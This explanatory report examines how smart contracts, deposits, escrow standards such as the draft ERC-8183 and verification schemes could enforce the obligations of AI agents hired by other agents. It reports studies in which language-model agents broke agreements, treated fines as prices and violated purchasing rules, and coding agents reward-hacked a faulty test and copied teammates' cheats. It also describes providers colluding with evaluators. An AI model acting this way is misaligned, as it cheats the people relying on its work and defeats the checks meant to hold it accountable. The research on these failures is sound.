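# Smart contracts and verification games for enforcing AI agents' obligations

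## What it means to enforce an AI agent's obligations by code

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It plans a step towards a goal, uses its tools to carry it out, observes the outcome and repeats the process. Companies already run such agents on their own documents and customer queries. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these agents to deal increasingly with agents run by other organisations, some of them unfamiliar. When one agent hires another, the client is the party that delegates the task and pays for it, and the provider is the agent that owes the work. The client needs some assurance that the work will be delivered, and the provider needs some assurance that it will be paid.

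In one family of proposals, a program that neither side can alter alone controls the money. It pays the provider once the work has passed some check. If the two sides disagree, it pays according to the result of a dispute procedure in which they can lose their deposits.

Suppose a retailer's agent needs 10,000 customer reviews analyzed and offers another agent 100 dollars to do it. The provider must run a named open model (a language model that anyone can download) over all the reviews, deliver code that passes an agreed test suite, and write a fair summary of the findings. Doing this properly costs the provider 60 dollars, leaving a profit of 40. If it took the money and delivered nothing, it would keep the full 100. Many partial frauds would also cost it less than honest work, such as running the model over 500 reviews and inventing the other 9,500 results.

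### Obligations

An obligation states who owes what to whom, by when, and what happens if the debtor fails. The provider owes the retailer three pieces of work by a deadline, and if it fails, it loses its fee and perhaps more. The retailer, in turn, owes the provider 100 dollars once the work is done.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines a contract as a constraint C, a function that takes the full history τ of what both parties did and what happened to them, and returns 1 if that history satisfies the contract and 0 if it does not. Because prices change and deliveries go missing, the parties do not have to satisfy the contract every time. A pair of strategies complies if it makes C(τ) = 1 with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. The definition also allows for incomplete contracts, whose terms either permit several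 courses of action or prove impossible to satisfy in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

The formula does not specify who computes C. In an experiment, the researchers translate the contract into a formal constraint and evaluate it themselves. Between two agents that have never met, someone has to check the work and submit a 0 or a 1 to the program that holds the money. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that step.

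### Enforcement, and what it is not

Enforcing an obligation means attaching a consequence to its breach, one that takes effect whether or not the party in breach cooperates. Other methods can make an agent more likely to meet its obligations, and some work quite well, but they tend to require access that a client does not have.

The simplest way to make an agent meet its obligations is to instruct it to. Sajja and colleagues built a test called ContractSim, in which two agents negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several simulated weeks, and nothing stops either from breaking it. Agents based on language models broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, and kept doing so when the contracts became easier to satisfy. Prompts that told the agents not to defect, or that set out institutional incentives against it, lowered the rate to between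 2.8 and 13.1 percent, though the agents also earned much less. The retailer can't rely on such prompts, however, because the provider's operator writes the provider's prompt and profits from a breach.

An agent may also break an instruction that its operator sincerely means. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing chatbots. Each had an environmental regulation in its standing instructions and a vendor list in which certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Including the rule in the instructions was not enough on its own to make an agent comply. Stating a penalty could even backfire, because it turned a duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured violation. This also matters for deposits, because an agent that treats a penalty as a price will pay it whenever the breach is worth more.

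Training can shape an agent's attitude to its obligations more deeply than instructions can. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts John Austin's theory, in which a legal duty amounts to the threat of a sanction, with H. L. A. Hart's, in which people can also themselves accept a rule as binding. An agent trained to have something like the attitude Hart describes would comply even without the threat of a sanction, which matters because sanctions for AI agents are hard to design. But a client can't easily confirm how a stranger trained their agent.

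Monitoring means watching a task's progress and results. It can reveal a breach, but the response depends on who controls the machine. *Agent Contracts* (2026) combines a soft measure, a prompt that gives the agent its remaining budget, with a hard one, an outside monitor that adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent when it exceeds a limit. The halt works regardless of what the agent does, but it can come one step late because the usage figures for a model call arrive only after the call finishes. This is real enforcement within one company, but the retailer cannot halt a program on someone else's computer, and halting it would not get the reviews analysed.

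Reputation is the public record of an agent's past reliability. It deters cheating by an agent that expects to need future work, but does little to stop one that plans to cheat once and return under a new name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can also build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

### Why ordinary remedies fit badly

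When people break contracts, courts can take their property. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that this doesn't work for an AI agent, because it has no legal personality or assets, it cannot be sued, and there is always a person or company behind it who holds the bank account or the keys. Xu concludes that smart contracts are the only enforcement mechanism left. That conclusion is too strong, because a court may well be able to reach the person or company behind the agent, depending on the law of agents and their operators. Even so, few firms would find it worth going to court over the retailer's 100 dollars.

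Many deals between agents will be much smaller than that. Xu notes that payment processors charge at least 30 cents plus a percentage, while an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model. The fixed fee alone is 300 times the price of the answer. An hour of a human arbitrator's time would cost far more than the deal is worth, and at the speeds Xu has in mind, the counterparty may have disappeared seconds after the deal.

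The counterparty may also be unknown from the start. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Ordinary management covers the first setting, and contracts between firms can cover much of the second. The case for enforcement by code is strongest in the third, where a client may know only the counterparty's cryptographic key.

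### Smart contracts, blockchains and oracles

The idea of automating the consequences of a breach predates blockchains and language-model agents. Nick Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as a computerised protocol that executes the terms of a contract, intended to reduce malicious and accidental exceptions and the need for trusted intermediaries. One of his examples was a car bought on credit. If the owner stops paying, the protocol transfers control of the car's digital keys to the bank. Once the loan is paid off, it permanently removes the bank's claim.

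Szabo (1996), in a longer essay also titled *Smart Contracts*, called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. He noted that "smart" did not imply artificial intelligence. The machine takes coins and dispenses a product, and neither buyer nor seller has to trust the other. The coins in the till must be worth less than it would cost to break in, and this limit applies to every later design.

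Szabo (1997), in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, addressed a problem much like the one agents pose. Police cannot arrest someone over a network, and the parties may live under different laws, so he looked for protections that did not rely on the police. These include proactive measures, which make a breach impossible or let each side walk away with little loss, and reactive measures, which punish or compensate afterwards. Reactive measures require verifiability, his term for the ability to prove to an adjudicator that a party has performed or breached the contract. He distinguished this from observability, the parties' ability to see each other's performance. The retailer's agent might see that a summary is slanted but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

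Szabo's protocols needed a place to run that neither party owned, and blockchains later supplied one. A blockchain is a ledger of signed transactions, with copies on many computers, called nodes. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains that nodes group transactions into blocks and link each block cryptographically to the one before it, so that any change to an old entry can be detected. The nodes follow fixed rules to decide which new blocks to accept. In normal operation, nobody can change a transaction after it is published. However, a group with more than half of the power to create blocks could replace recent history, though this is usually prohibitively expensive.

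A smart contract is a program that users deploy to a blockchain and that the blockchain's nodes execute. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, a contract has its own balance and no user controls it, according to the project's *Introduction to smart contracts*. It runs as written, and nobody can reverse a transaction with it. Users call its functions by sending signed transactions. Every node that runs the code must arrive at the same result, which the network then records, including any payment. Yaga and colleagues stress that the parties must still trust, above all, that the code is free of flaws and that most of the network is not colluding. On public networks such as Ethereum, the caller also pays for the computation, and the network limits how much computation a single call may use. A contract can therefore compare two numbers or check a signature, but it cannot run a language model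 over 10,000 reviews.

A second restriction is that smart contracts cannot fetch outside information. If a contract looked up an exchange rate on a website, the nodes would query the site at slightly different moments, get different answers, and be unable to agree on the result. Contracts therefore depend on an oracle, which is any arrangement that supplies a smart contract with a fact or a verdict from outside the blockchain. Typically, a separate program obtains the fact and writes it to the ledger, where every node reads the same value.

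An oracle gives a network's nodes outside data they can agree on, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true. Yaga and colleagues note that when someone buys a physical item with cryptocurrency, the network can't establish on its own whether the seller shipped it. A sensor or a person has to report that, and sensors fail and people lie. Ethereum's page on *Oracles* adds that paying a single data supplier for accuracy does not guarantee its honesty, and that the danger grows with the amount of money that depends on the answer. Szabo's car had the same problem. He noted that it would be rude to disable the car at 75 miles an hour on the freeway, and a protocol that avoids this needs a reliable reading of the speed.

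### A scheme for AI agents

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, published a proposal that ties these pieces together for AI agents. The client and provider first negotiate, in ordinary language if they like, and then turn the result into a smart contract that pairs each requirement with a way of verifying it and an automatic penalty for breach. The contract has to protect the provider as rigorously as the client. It sets compensation in case the client cancels and allows the two to renegotiate when outside events disrupt the plan. They also agree beforehand how often the provider will report and who may see which data.

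The client's payment goes into escrow, where the contract holds it until a stated condition releases it. Before starting work, the provider adds a deposit, which it stands to lose. Verification can then take four forms:

- The client inspects the outcome directly, which suits work such as code that comes with tests.
- A third party audits it. This may be a specialised agent, a certified human expert or a panel.
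- The provider supplies a cryptographic proof, a piece of data that lets others confirm that a particular program, run on a particular input, produced a particular output. The input can stay secret.
- Several agents evaluate the result in a game that rewards those who side with the majority, which Tomašev and colleagues call game-theoretic consensus. They place verification games under this heading, though a verification game in the strict sense counts no votes. It narrows a disagreement about a computation to one small step and re-runs that step.

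For work that is hard to verify, settlement is optimistic. The contract assumes that the provider has succeeded unless the client challenges the result within a set period, the dispute window, and puts up a deposit matching the provider's. If no algorithm can resolve the challenge, an adjudication panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or forfeits the locked funds according to its ruling. If an error is found after the window closes, the provider loses some reputation but no money. When a provider subcontracts, each agent answers to the one that hired it, so the retailer would hold its provider liable for a subcontractor's failure, and the provider would have to seek redress from the subcontractor.

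In this design, the contract releases the escrow when it receives a signed message of approval from the client or an authorised third party. A smart contract can check a signature with near certainty, but a valid signature shows only that someone approved the work, so the scheme depends heavily on the signer, who acts as the oracle. Tomašev and colleagues propose to rely less on the signer by splitting tasks until an available method can verify each piece, a rule they call contract-first decomposition. Their paper reports no trial of the scheme, and it leaves open how large the deposits should be and how often a panel would rule correctly.

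The retailer's job shows that some duties are harder to verify than others. Its contract is satisfied only if all three duties are met, so C = C₁ × C₂ × C₃, which is zero if any factor is zero.

C₂, the code, is the easiest to check because either side can run the test suite and see whether the code passes. The tests may miss faults that matter to the retailer, but the provider never promised to avoid those faults.

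C₁, the model run, also has a right answer, provided the contract fixes the model, its settings and the reviews. But ten thousand labels from a smaller, cheaper model can look much like labels from the right one. The obvious way to check is to repeat the run and pay for it again, but the retailer hired someone else to avoid doing that work.

C₃ concerns whether the summary is fair, and no program computes that. One draft might open with complaints about late deliveries and leave the praise for low prices to the last line. Two people with no stake in the matter could read all the reviews and still disagree about whether that draft was fair. This is a contested judgement, a question on which informed and honest judges can differ. The smart contract can still transfer the 100 dollars according to a judge's ruling, but it will do so whether or not the ruling is correct.

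## Deposits that make a promise costly to break

The retailer's provider earns 40 dollars if it does the work, and 100 if it does nothing and nobody notices. A deposit makes doing nothing less profitable on average, because the contract takes both the deposit and the fee if a check exposes a breach. This works even if the provider is dishonest, as long as it or its owner prefers more money to less.

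### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the provider must choose between doing all of the work and doing none of it, and suppose the check never condemns honest work. Let F be the fee, w the cost of the work, D the deposit and p the chance that the check catches a breach. An honest provider gets its deposit back and earns F − w. A provider that shirks keeps the fee with probability 1 − p and loses the deposit with probability p, so on average it makes (1 − p) × F − p × D. Honest work pays at least as well as shirking when

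p × L ≥ w

where L = F + D is all that the provider loses when the check catches it, the withheld fee plus the deposit.

In the retailer's job F is 100 and w is 60. If the check catches one breach in ten, L must be at least 600, so the provider has to deposit 500 dollars on top of the fee it stands to lose. Shirking then earns the provider 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 dollars on average, the same as honest work, and a slightly larger deposit makes honest work more profitable. With no deposit, the retailer would have to catch 60 percent of breaches.

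The retailer could also reach an L of 600 by raising the fee to 600 and asking for no deposit. That would deter shirking just as well, but the retailer would pay 600 dollars every time for work that costs 60. The main argument for using a deposit is that it goes back to the honest provider.

A better check raises p, which also helps. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyses a client who can pay to inspect which model a provider ran. If the client can afford the inspection and it reveals the model, the provider has no incentive to substitute a cheaper one.

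Most cheating is partial, in which case w is the amount the provider saves. Suppose it saves 30 dollars by running a cheaper model on some of the reviews, and the check catches this only 2 percent of the time. L must now be 1,500 dollars, although the fraud is half the size. Subtle frauds therefore determine how large a deposit the client should ask for.

The formula treats p and L as interchangeable, so an enormous deposit could make up for checking only one job in a thousand, but this assumes that the judge never errs and that p is fixed. A judge who sometimes errs will also take deposits from honest providers, and few of them would risk thousands of dollars on a 100-dollar job. The value of p also depends on whether somebody finds it worthwhile to check.

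### Deposits on both sides

Sometimes two agents owe each other work. Suppose agents A and B agree to swap data sets. Preparing a data set costs its owner 10 dollars, and receiving the other one is worth 20. If both deliver, each gains 10. But whatever B does, A is 10 dollars better off not delivering, and the same holds for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent follows its own interest, so neither delivers and both end up with nothing.

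Now suppose each agent deposits 15 dollars, which goes to the other agent if the depositor fails to deliver. Each cell gives A's gain and then B's, in dollars.

| | Without deposits: B delivers | Without deposits: B doesn't | With deposits: B delivers | With deposits: B doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivers | 10, 10 | −10, 20 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| A doesn't | 20, −10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

With the deposits in place, A does better by delivering, getting 10 dollars rather than 5 if B delivers and 5 rather than 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B. Any deposit above 10 dollars has this effect if every failure is detected. If only half of failures are detected, the deposits must exceed 20 dollars.

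*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from a single exchange to long interactions. The agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents based on the state of the game and everyone's actions. The transfers add up to zero. The contract binds everyone if all the other agents accept it; otherwise, they play the original game.

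They proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game yields the largest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent does the best it can for itself at every point the game could reach, given what the others do. The result holds because the proposer can write a contract that makes any departure from the best joint plan unprofitable and leaves the others just willing to sign. The proposer keeps the rest, which is the entire gain from cooperating, so it does best when the total is as large as possible.

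The theorem assumes a rich enough set of contracts, with transfers large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by breaking its promise. It also assumes full observation, meaning that everyone can see the state of the game and the contract can respond to what each agent did. The retailer's job doesn't meet this last condition, because a smart contract cannot observe the model runs or whether the summary is fair.

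The researchers tested the idea in single-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma and in simulations of traffic, pollution control and a shared resource. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the first version of the work, reported that standard learning algorithms found socially optimal behaviour once they could sign contracts. The 2024 version added a training method because agents that rarely try a good contract never learn its value.

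### What language models do when an agreement binds

Those agents learned each game from scratch, whereas a language model starts with habits from its training. Until recently, nobody knew whether a binding agreement would change a language model's behavior in the same way.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without contracts or reputation systems, the models almost always defected. They averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The researchers then let the players propose contracts with payments that depended on the players' actions, vote for one, and each decide whether to sign it. The average rose to 0.80. With reputation systems instead of contracts, it was only 0.23 to 0.32.

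The gains were uneven, much as the theory of the proposer's advantage suggests. With contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged a payoff of 1.14, which is higher than the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Refusing every contract and defecting also remained an equilibrium, so making contracts available does not guarantee that agents will sign them.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises with agreements enforced by code. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move, and often needed chips that only the other player held. When the players could only promise to cover each other's moves, they broke 32 percent of the promises that came due, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen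 model. When code carried out the agreed transfers instead, a player that lacked the chips for a transfer when it fell due scored zero for the whole game, which resembles losing a deposit. Joint reward rose from 77 percent of the maximum with promises to 89 percent with code. The study tested six models, large and small, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each arrangement.

A variant of that experiment kept the agreement in ordinary language and had another model decide whether it covered each move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games, compared with 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with a contract written in code. The judging model was accurate, and Wyse and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to players who relied on the contract and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

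*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some models follow payoffs. In its scenario, a seller can spend 8,000 dollars adapting a unit to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10,000 to 22,000. The buyer holds an option to purchase at 15,000. If the option is the only way to buy, the buyer will use it on an adapted unit but not on a plain one, so adapting earns the seller 7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and name a new price, it can offer almost nothing once the seller has spent the money, and the seller does best to accept.

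With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in the two roles, sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the renegotiable option had raised the share of pairs with investment from 41.5 to 67.2 percent. No seller adapted when the researchers lowered the price so far that the buyer would purchase even a plain unit, so the models were not just reacting to the word "option".

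A deposit between agents like these would have to be just as firm. If the client can waive the forfeit afterwards, a provider that breaks its promise can bargain the penalty down, and it may count on doing so from the start. A contract that neither side can alter has the advantage of preventing this. However, the games had complete rules and certain consequences, whereas a provider with a deposit at stake usually has to guess p.

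### Committing in order to extort

An agent can also use a smart contract to bind itself in order to gain more than its share. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a game as a tree of possible moves and a smart contract as a cut in that tree, which removes some of the player's own later moves before play begins. A threat that would otherwise not be believed becomes credible because the player can no longer back down. They prove that giving one player this power is equivalent to a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds.

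In the data swap, A and B gain 10 dollars each when both have put down deposits. Suppose A now demands an extra 9 dollars from B. B can refuse, because A would still rather swap evenly and gain 10 dollars than walk away with nothing. But suppose A first places its data under a contract that A cannot change and that releases the data only in return for B's data and 9 dollars. B must then choose between gaining 1 dollar and gaining nothing. If B accepts, A ends up with 19 of the 20 dollars, which B could have had by committing first.

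In that game the loser still gains a dollar. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an example in which the loser would have been better off without the game. The first player commits to ruin both sides unless the second picks an outcome in which the second loses 1 and the first gains 1. The second player picks that outcome, so the ruin never happens. The second player can't protect itself just by deploying its own contract. If the first player's contract can depend on the second's, it can punish the second player for making the wrong commitment.

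An agent can efficiently work out in advance whether a counterparty's contract is a trap if there are only two contracts and no hidden information. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist. Later work studies such contracts in particular systems, as in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023). *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines how a designer can find rules that commitments made through such contracts leave unchanged.

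Competition gives B some protection, because B can ignore A's demand if another agent sells the same data. That protection ends once B has locked money into a contract that pays out only with A's approval. A large deposit meant to discipline the provider can therefore also expose it to a client's threats.

The models that respond most precisely to deposits may also be the easiest to exploit. In the hold-up games without a contract, buyers typically offered 0 or 1 for a unit worth 10, and every game ended in a sale. An agent that accepts any offer better than nothing will pay an extortionist for the same reason it keeps a promise backed by a deposit, which is that the alternative would leave it worse off.

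### Who bears the loss

When a contract confiscates a deposit, the agent's owner bears the loss rather than the model. The deposit can still help because the owner, unlike the client, controls the agent, and the risk of losing money gives the owner a reason to choose a better model or check the work before it goes out. This effect is slow, though, and for any single job it still matters whether the agent takes its owner's loss into account.

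Okamoto and colleagues come closest to measuring that, since the fine in their purchasing experiment falls on the company, not the chatbot. Buying from an uncertified supplier saved 2,400 dollars. When the prompt required certification and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added to the prompt that a breach carried a fine of 2,400 dollars and that an audit was unlikely. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4.

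The expected penalty, p × L, was now well below the saving, so a calculating agent would break the rule. But the same models had obeyed when the expected penalty was zero. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickups led more parents to come late because they treated the fine as a price. For models of this kind, a deposit below the threshold may be worse than no deposit.

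A heavy penalty did not always restore compliance either. Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 percent of the time when it faced a likely audit and a fine of 7,200 dollars, even though breaking the rule had a clearly higher expected cost than following it. The prompt in that condition also said that certified suppliers were not mandatory, which may explain much of the result, but an agent that only compared expected costs would have ignored that wording.

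Other results are consistent with this. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and moved closer to the game-theoretic prediction when they deliberated more. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the size of the stakes affected how smaller models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the choices of a player who maximises expected money, just as p × L ≥ w gives the same answer in dollars and in cents.

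Some breaches are not deliberate, which limits what a deposit can deter. In Sajja and colleagues' catering simulation, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped because it judged forfeiting the payment cheaper than performing. A larger deposit would have changed that calculation. But in a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, only about 56 percent of suppliers' breaches looked deliberate, against 94 percent of customers'. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise what their tools do not allow them to deliver. A deposit can compensate the client for such a failure, but it deters the promise only if the agent or its owner knows the agent's limits before accepting the job.

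A deposit costs little for a provider with plenty of money. At 10 percent annual interest, locking up 500 dollars for a week costs about a dollar. But a new or poor provider may have no deposit to offer, and one with only 50 dollars can bring L to no more than 150, so the retailer would have to catch 40 percent of breaches instead of 10 percent. A backer could post the rest, but it would then carry the risk and need its own way of judging the provider. Large deposits therefore favour established firms, even over newcomers that would have done honest work.

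*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave teams of coding agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. The team's record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it there also cheated. This result might seem to cast doubt on penalties altogether.

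The agents in that experiment had no money at stake, so a rejected cheat brought no further loss, as a forfeited deposit would. In most of the other experiments in the series, correct code also failed the faulty test and was labelled "rejected", so an honest agent had no better outcome to protect. One condition came a little closer to a penalty. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the teammate responsible "was penalized", copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The penalty was unspecified, and it fell on the teammate rather than on the agent deciding whether to copy.

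If a reviewer catches 171 of 172 cheats, p is above 0.99. At that rate, the retailer could deter a provider motivated by money without a deposit, just by withholding the 100-dollar fee when the provider is caught. Vaid's agents had no fee to lose, so it remains untested whether the 59 that cheated would still have done so with a fee at stake.

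## Escrow contracts that tie payment to performance

A client that holds the fee itself can withhold it from an honest provider as easily as from one that cheats. An escrow contract takes the money before the work starts and releases it only by fixed rules. Those rules must also cover what happens when someone fails to act as required, which greatly affects who can exploit whom.

### A draft standard for jobs between agents

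In February 2026, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common form for such contracts on Ethereum. An ERC is a convention that lets contracts by different programmers work together, and this one is still a draft. A client creates and funds a job, a provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the contract pays. The evaluator is a single blockchain address that the client names when it creates the job. The address can belong to a person, a company, an AI model, the client itself, or another contract, such as one that checks a cryptographic proof.

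A job moves through these states:

| State of the job | Who can act, and where the job goes next |
|---|---|
| Open: the client has created the job but locked no money | The client funds it (Funded) or cancels it (Rejected) |
| Funded: the contract holds the fee | The provider submits work (Submitted), or the evaluator rejects the job (Rejected). After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund (Expired) |
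| Submitted: the provider has declared the work finished | The evaluator approves (Completed) or rejects (Rejected). After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund (Expired) |
| Completed | Final. The contract pays the provider |
| Rejected or Expired | Final. The contract returns any money it holds to the client |

The retailer's agent creates the 100-dollar job by specifying a provider, an evaluator, a deadline and the three duties. The two sides agree on the price, and the retailer's agent pays 100 dollars in a digital token into the contract. The payment call includes the price the agent expects, so the provider can't raise it at the last moment. The provider then runs the model, writes the code and the summary, and submits a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. The files stay off the blockchain. The evaluator fetches and examines them, and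 if it approves, the contract pays the provider 100 dollars less any platform fee.

The evaluator gives one verdict on all three duties. If the model run and the code are sound but the summary is slanted, the evaluator must still either release or refund the full 100 dollars. The retailer could instead create three separate jobs, each with its own fee and evaluator, so that a dispute about the summary would not delay payment for the code.

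The draft doesn't require a deposit from the provider. Without one, the evaluator would have to catch 60 percent of breaches, as in the previous section.

A client can add rules with a hook, an extra contract that it attaches to the job at the start. The escrow contract calls the hook before and after most actions, and the hook can block or undo the action. Crapis and colleagues give the example of an auction in which providers sign their bids off the blockchain and a hook confirms that the winner signed the price the client entered. In another example, a provider has to convert one currency into another. The hook collects the converted money when the provider submits, and passes it on only after the evaluator approves. A hook could collect a provider's deposit in a similar way.

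A dishonest client can also exploit hooks by attaching one that blocks every submission. The job then stays in the Funded state until the deadline, after which the client takes its refund, because Crapis and colleagues deliberately prevented hooks from interfering with refunds. If the provider has already sent the files, the client gets them without paying. The draft advises clients to audit hooks, but providers have at least as much reason to do so. In the draft's sample code, an administrator must approve each hook before anyone can use it, which lowers this risk.

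In the reference implementation by erc-8183, the project that maintains the standard's code, that administrator can also pause jobs and make emergency withdrawals during the pause. This means a third party can move money that neither the client nor the provider can move alone.

### When somebody stays silent

Suppose properly done work is worth 150 dollars to the retailer. If all goes well, the retailer gains 50 dollars and the provider gains 40.

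If the provider disappears after the retailer has funded the job, the retailer gets its 100 dollars back at the deadline and loses only time. The retailer also gets this refund if the provider submits the work but the evaluator crashes, forgets or ignores the job. The provider then loses the 60 dollars it spent on the work, even though nobody has found fault with it, and the retailer gains 150 dollars if it already has the files.

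The job stays open after the deadline until someone claims the refund. The evaluator can still approve the work until then, so a late evaluator has to act before the client does. The reference implementation gives the evaluator an extra hour after the deadline during which nobody can claim a refund on submitted work. This helps if the evaluator has a brief outage, but not if it goes offline permanently.

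A client that is its own evaluator can take the work without paying, even when there is no outage. It can reject the work at once or wait for the refund. Crapis and colleagues argue that a job with a single evaluator protects the provider, because the client can't pull back its money after work has begun. That protection disappears when the client is the evaluator, so the provider is in effect extending credit to the client. The client can even reject a half-finished job before the provider submits it, and the draft doesn't give the provider the compensation for cancellation that Tomašev and colleagues want in every contract.

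The reverse fraud is also possible. In the *ERC-8183* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a developer forum for discussing such proposals, a contributor called agenttech described a provider that secretly controls the evaluator's address. The provider submits nothing of value, approves its own submission and collects the fee. The public record shows a normal completed job, so a reputation system built on that record would count the fraud in the provider's favour.

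Crapis and colleagues admit most of this in their security considerations. The evaluator is trusted, so a malicious one can approve or reject work as it likes. There is no arbitration, and a rejection or an expiry is final. For valuable jobs, they recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to put up a stake.

### Proposed repairs

In the *ERC-8183* thread, a reputation service called Sentinel proposed a remedy for absent evaluators. The job's evaluator would be a contract instead of an address belonging to a person or company. An outside service would examine the work and post its verdict to that contract. Anyone, including the provider, could then trigger the payment, so the provider could still collect its fee if the service went offline after posting. If the service never posted a verdict, the client would still get the refund.

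The evaluator's pay may affect whether it posts a decision. In the draft's sample code, the evaluator earns a fee only if it approves, which gives it a reason to approve everything. In the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer called Bakugo32, who has built an implementation with the group Demsys, proposed paying the evaluator for a rejection as well, and nothing if the job expires. With a fee of 0.5 percent, of which the evaluator receives four fifths, it would earn 40 cents on the retailer's job. The retailer saves 100 dollars if the evaluator stays silent, so it could offer the evaluator far more than 40 cents to do so. Evaluators in this implementation also forfeit part of a stake when a job expires. To prevent such bribes, the forfeit would have to exceed the most the client would pay.

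The same implementation prevents clients from appointing themselves as evaluators. Would-be evaluators lock up a stake and wait a day, and the contract then randomly draws one for each job, with better odds for larger stakes. A provider can still join the pool under another address, but it may not be drawn for its own job. If it controls a share s of all the stakes and honest evaluators always notice missing work, doing nothing earns it 100 × s dollars on average, compared with 40 dollars for doing the job. It would therefore need more than 40 percent of the pool to profit from cheating. That share is hard to reach in a large pool but easier in a new one, where a handful of evaluators may hold all the stakes. Bakugo32 conceded that a contract can check that two addresses differ, but not that different people control them.

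Agenttech suggested adding an arbitrator to whom either side could appeal the evaluator's decision. This would give victims of collusion recourse, but someone would have to choose and pay the arbitrator, and the provider would wait longer for its money.

In one test job, the evaluator was Agent Health Monitor, a service that scores agents by the history of their blockchain wallets. It gave the provider 58 out of 100 but marked its confidence as insufficient because the wallet had no history. It could approve, reject, or let the job expire and lose some stake, and it approved. In the *ERC-8183* thread, Bakugo32 asked whether evaluators needed a way to abstain. The service's developer argued that they did not, because the next evaluator might abstain too, evaluators would use the option to avoid hard cases, and the record of the verdict can already include a note on confidence. The others agreed,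 and the discussion later settled on keeping the verdict binary and combining several opinions, where needed, before anyone calls the contract.

The contract paid the full fee based on a score that was about the provider's wallet, not the work, and that the evaluator itself considered unreliable. The note on confidence may help someone reading the record later, but it doesn't affect the payment, so an evaluator with no opinion still has to choose who bears the loss.

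Other contributors objected that rejection is final. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the developer mlegls compared the draft with Alkahest, an existing escrow system that has no rejected state. If a provider's work fails in Alkahest, the provider can revise it and try again until the deadline, and other providers can also try. One of the standard's implementers replied that providers should gather feedback before they submit, and that submission is a commitment to their best work. For the retailer's job, Alkahest's rule seems better suited to the code, where the provider can learn from a failed test what to fix. For the summary, it could keep the provider revising until the deadline to please one evaluator.

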